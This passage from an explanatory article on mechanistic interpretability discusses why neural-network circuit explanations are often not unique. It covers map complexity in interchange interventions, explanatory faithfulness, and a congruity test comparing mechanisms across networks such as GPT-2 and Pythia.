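On the first task, every kind of map, including the nonlinear ones, scored near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector and then calculates the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, because the information seemed to be present in the activations. A low or high score can therefore reflect how flexible the map is instead of how the network works.

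The complexity of the map is more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their results followed roughly the same course as the model's accuracy. Training made the variable accessible to simpler maps. Reporting IIA for several levels of complexity, with an untrained model as a control, would show this change, which a single score would miss.

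But researchers have not agreed on how complex the map may be. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial alignments, yet there is evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Researchers who train probes (small models that predict a variable from activations) faced the same choice between simplicity and accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it.

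### Accepting any explanation that works

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues give an example from a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics warned that its interventions might act through normally dormant pathways. Its defenders replied, among other points, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network's behaviour.

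Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the explanation describes how the network works, and the explanation is then only as reliable as the range of tests it has passed. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities but identical predictions. Rival circuits, however, often lead to different predictions. In the four-neuron XOR network, the OR–AND account predicts that deleting the OR neuron will change the answer for (1, 0), while the other account correctly predicts no change. Both accounts perfectly predict the outputs of the intact network, but anyone planning to prune it needs to know which one is right about the deletion.

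### Restricting what counts as an explanation

A second reply is to rule out most candidates in advance. The simplest way is to prefer the smallest circuit. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this still left more than one circuit, and they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every component, with causal evidence for any it leaves out. Both two-neuron circuits in the XOR example would fail that requirement.

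In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose restricting an explanation's intermediate steps. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network, while explanatory faithfulness requires the activations it implies to match the network's at each layer. The second requirement excludes an algorithm that reaches the right answer by different steps. But like the stage tests of Palumbo and colleagues, it works only if the translation between variables and activations is also limited. The results with nonlinear maps show how much of the match a flexible translation can produce by itself.

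Any conclusion drawn from a restricted set of explanations depends on the restriction. For example, if an analyst allows only linear maps and finds a single match, that match is unique among linear maps, but the network may still use a nonlinear code.

### Grouping explanations by their implementations

A third reply is to check whether two networks share an explanation, instead of comparing explanations one by one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this without requiring anyone to say what the explanation is. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

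Its test, called congruity, creates variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks share an explanation, each should win about half the time. With n rounds of two comparisons each, and s wins for the network's own variant,

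congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Over ten rounds, 20 wins give a congruity of 0, and 10 wins give a congruity of 1.

The paper first tests this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Six hand-written algorithms perform this check, four by sorting and two by counting, and 100 networks were trained to implement each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

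On the Mary-and-John task, the paper compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less similar even if the mechanism were the same. The result for the permutation networks is stronger evidence because their algorithms are known.

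This approach does not describe the algorithm. If two language models are congruent, an analyst who understands one can apply that understanding to the other, but an analyst who understands neither learns only that they match. For trained models, the test also has to start with a circuit, because someone must decide which components can change without affecting the explanation. If several circuits pass the usual tests, that decision is uncertain.

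Whether two explanations are equivalent also depends on the level of detail and on which alignments between networks and algorithms are allowed. The paper cites a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that almost any network implements almost any explanation if every alignment is allowed. All explanations of a task then become equivalent.
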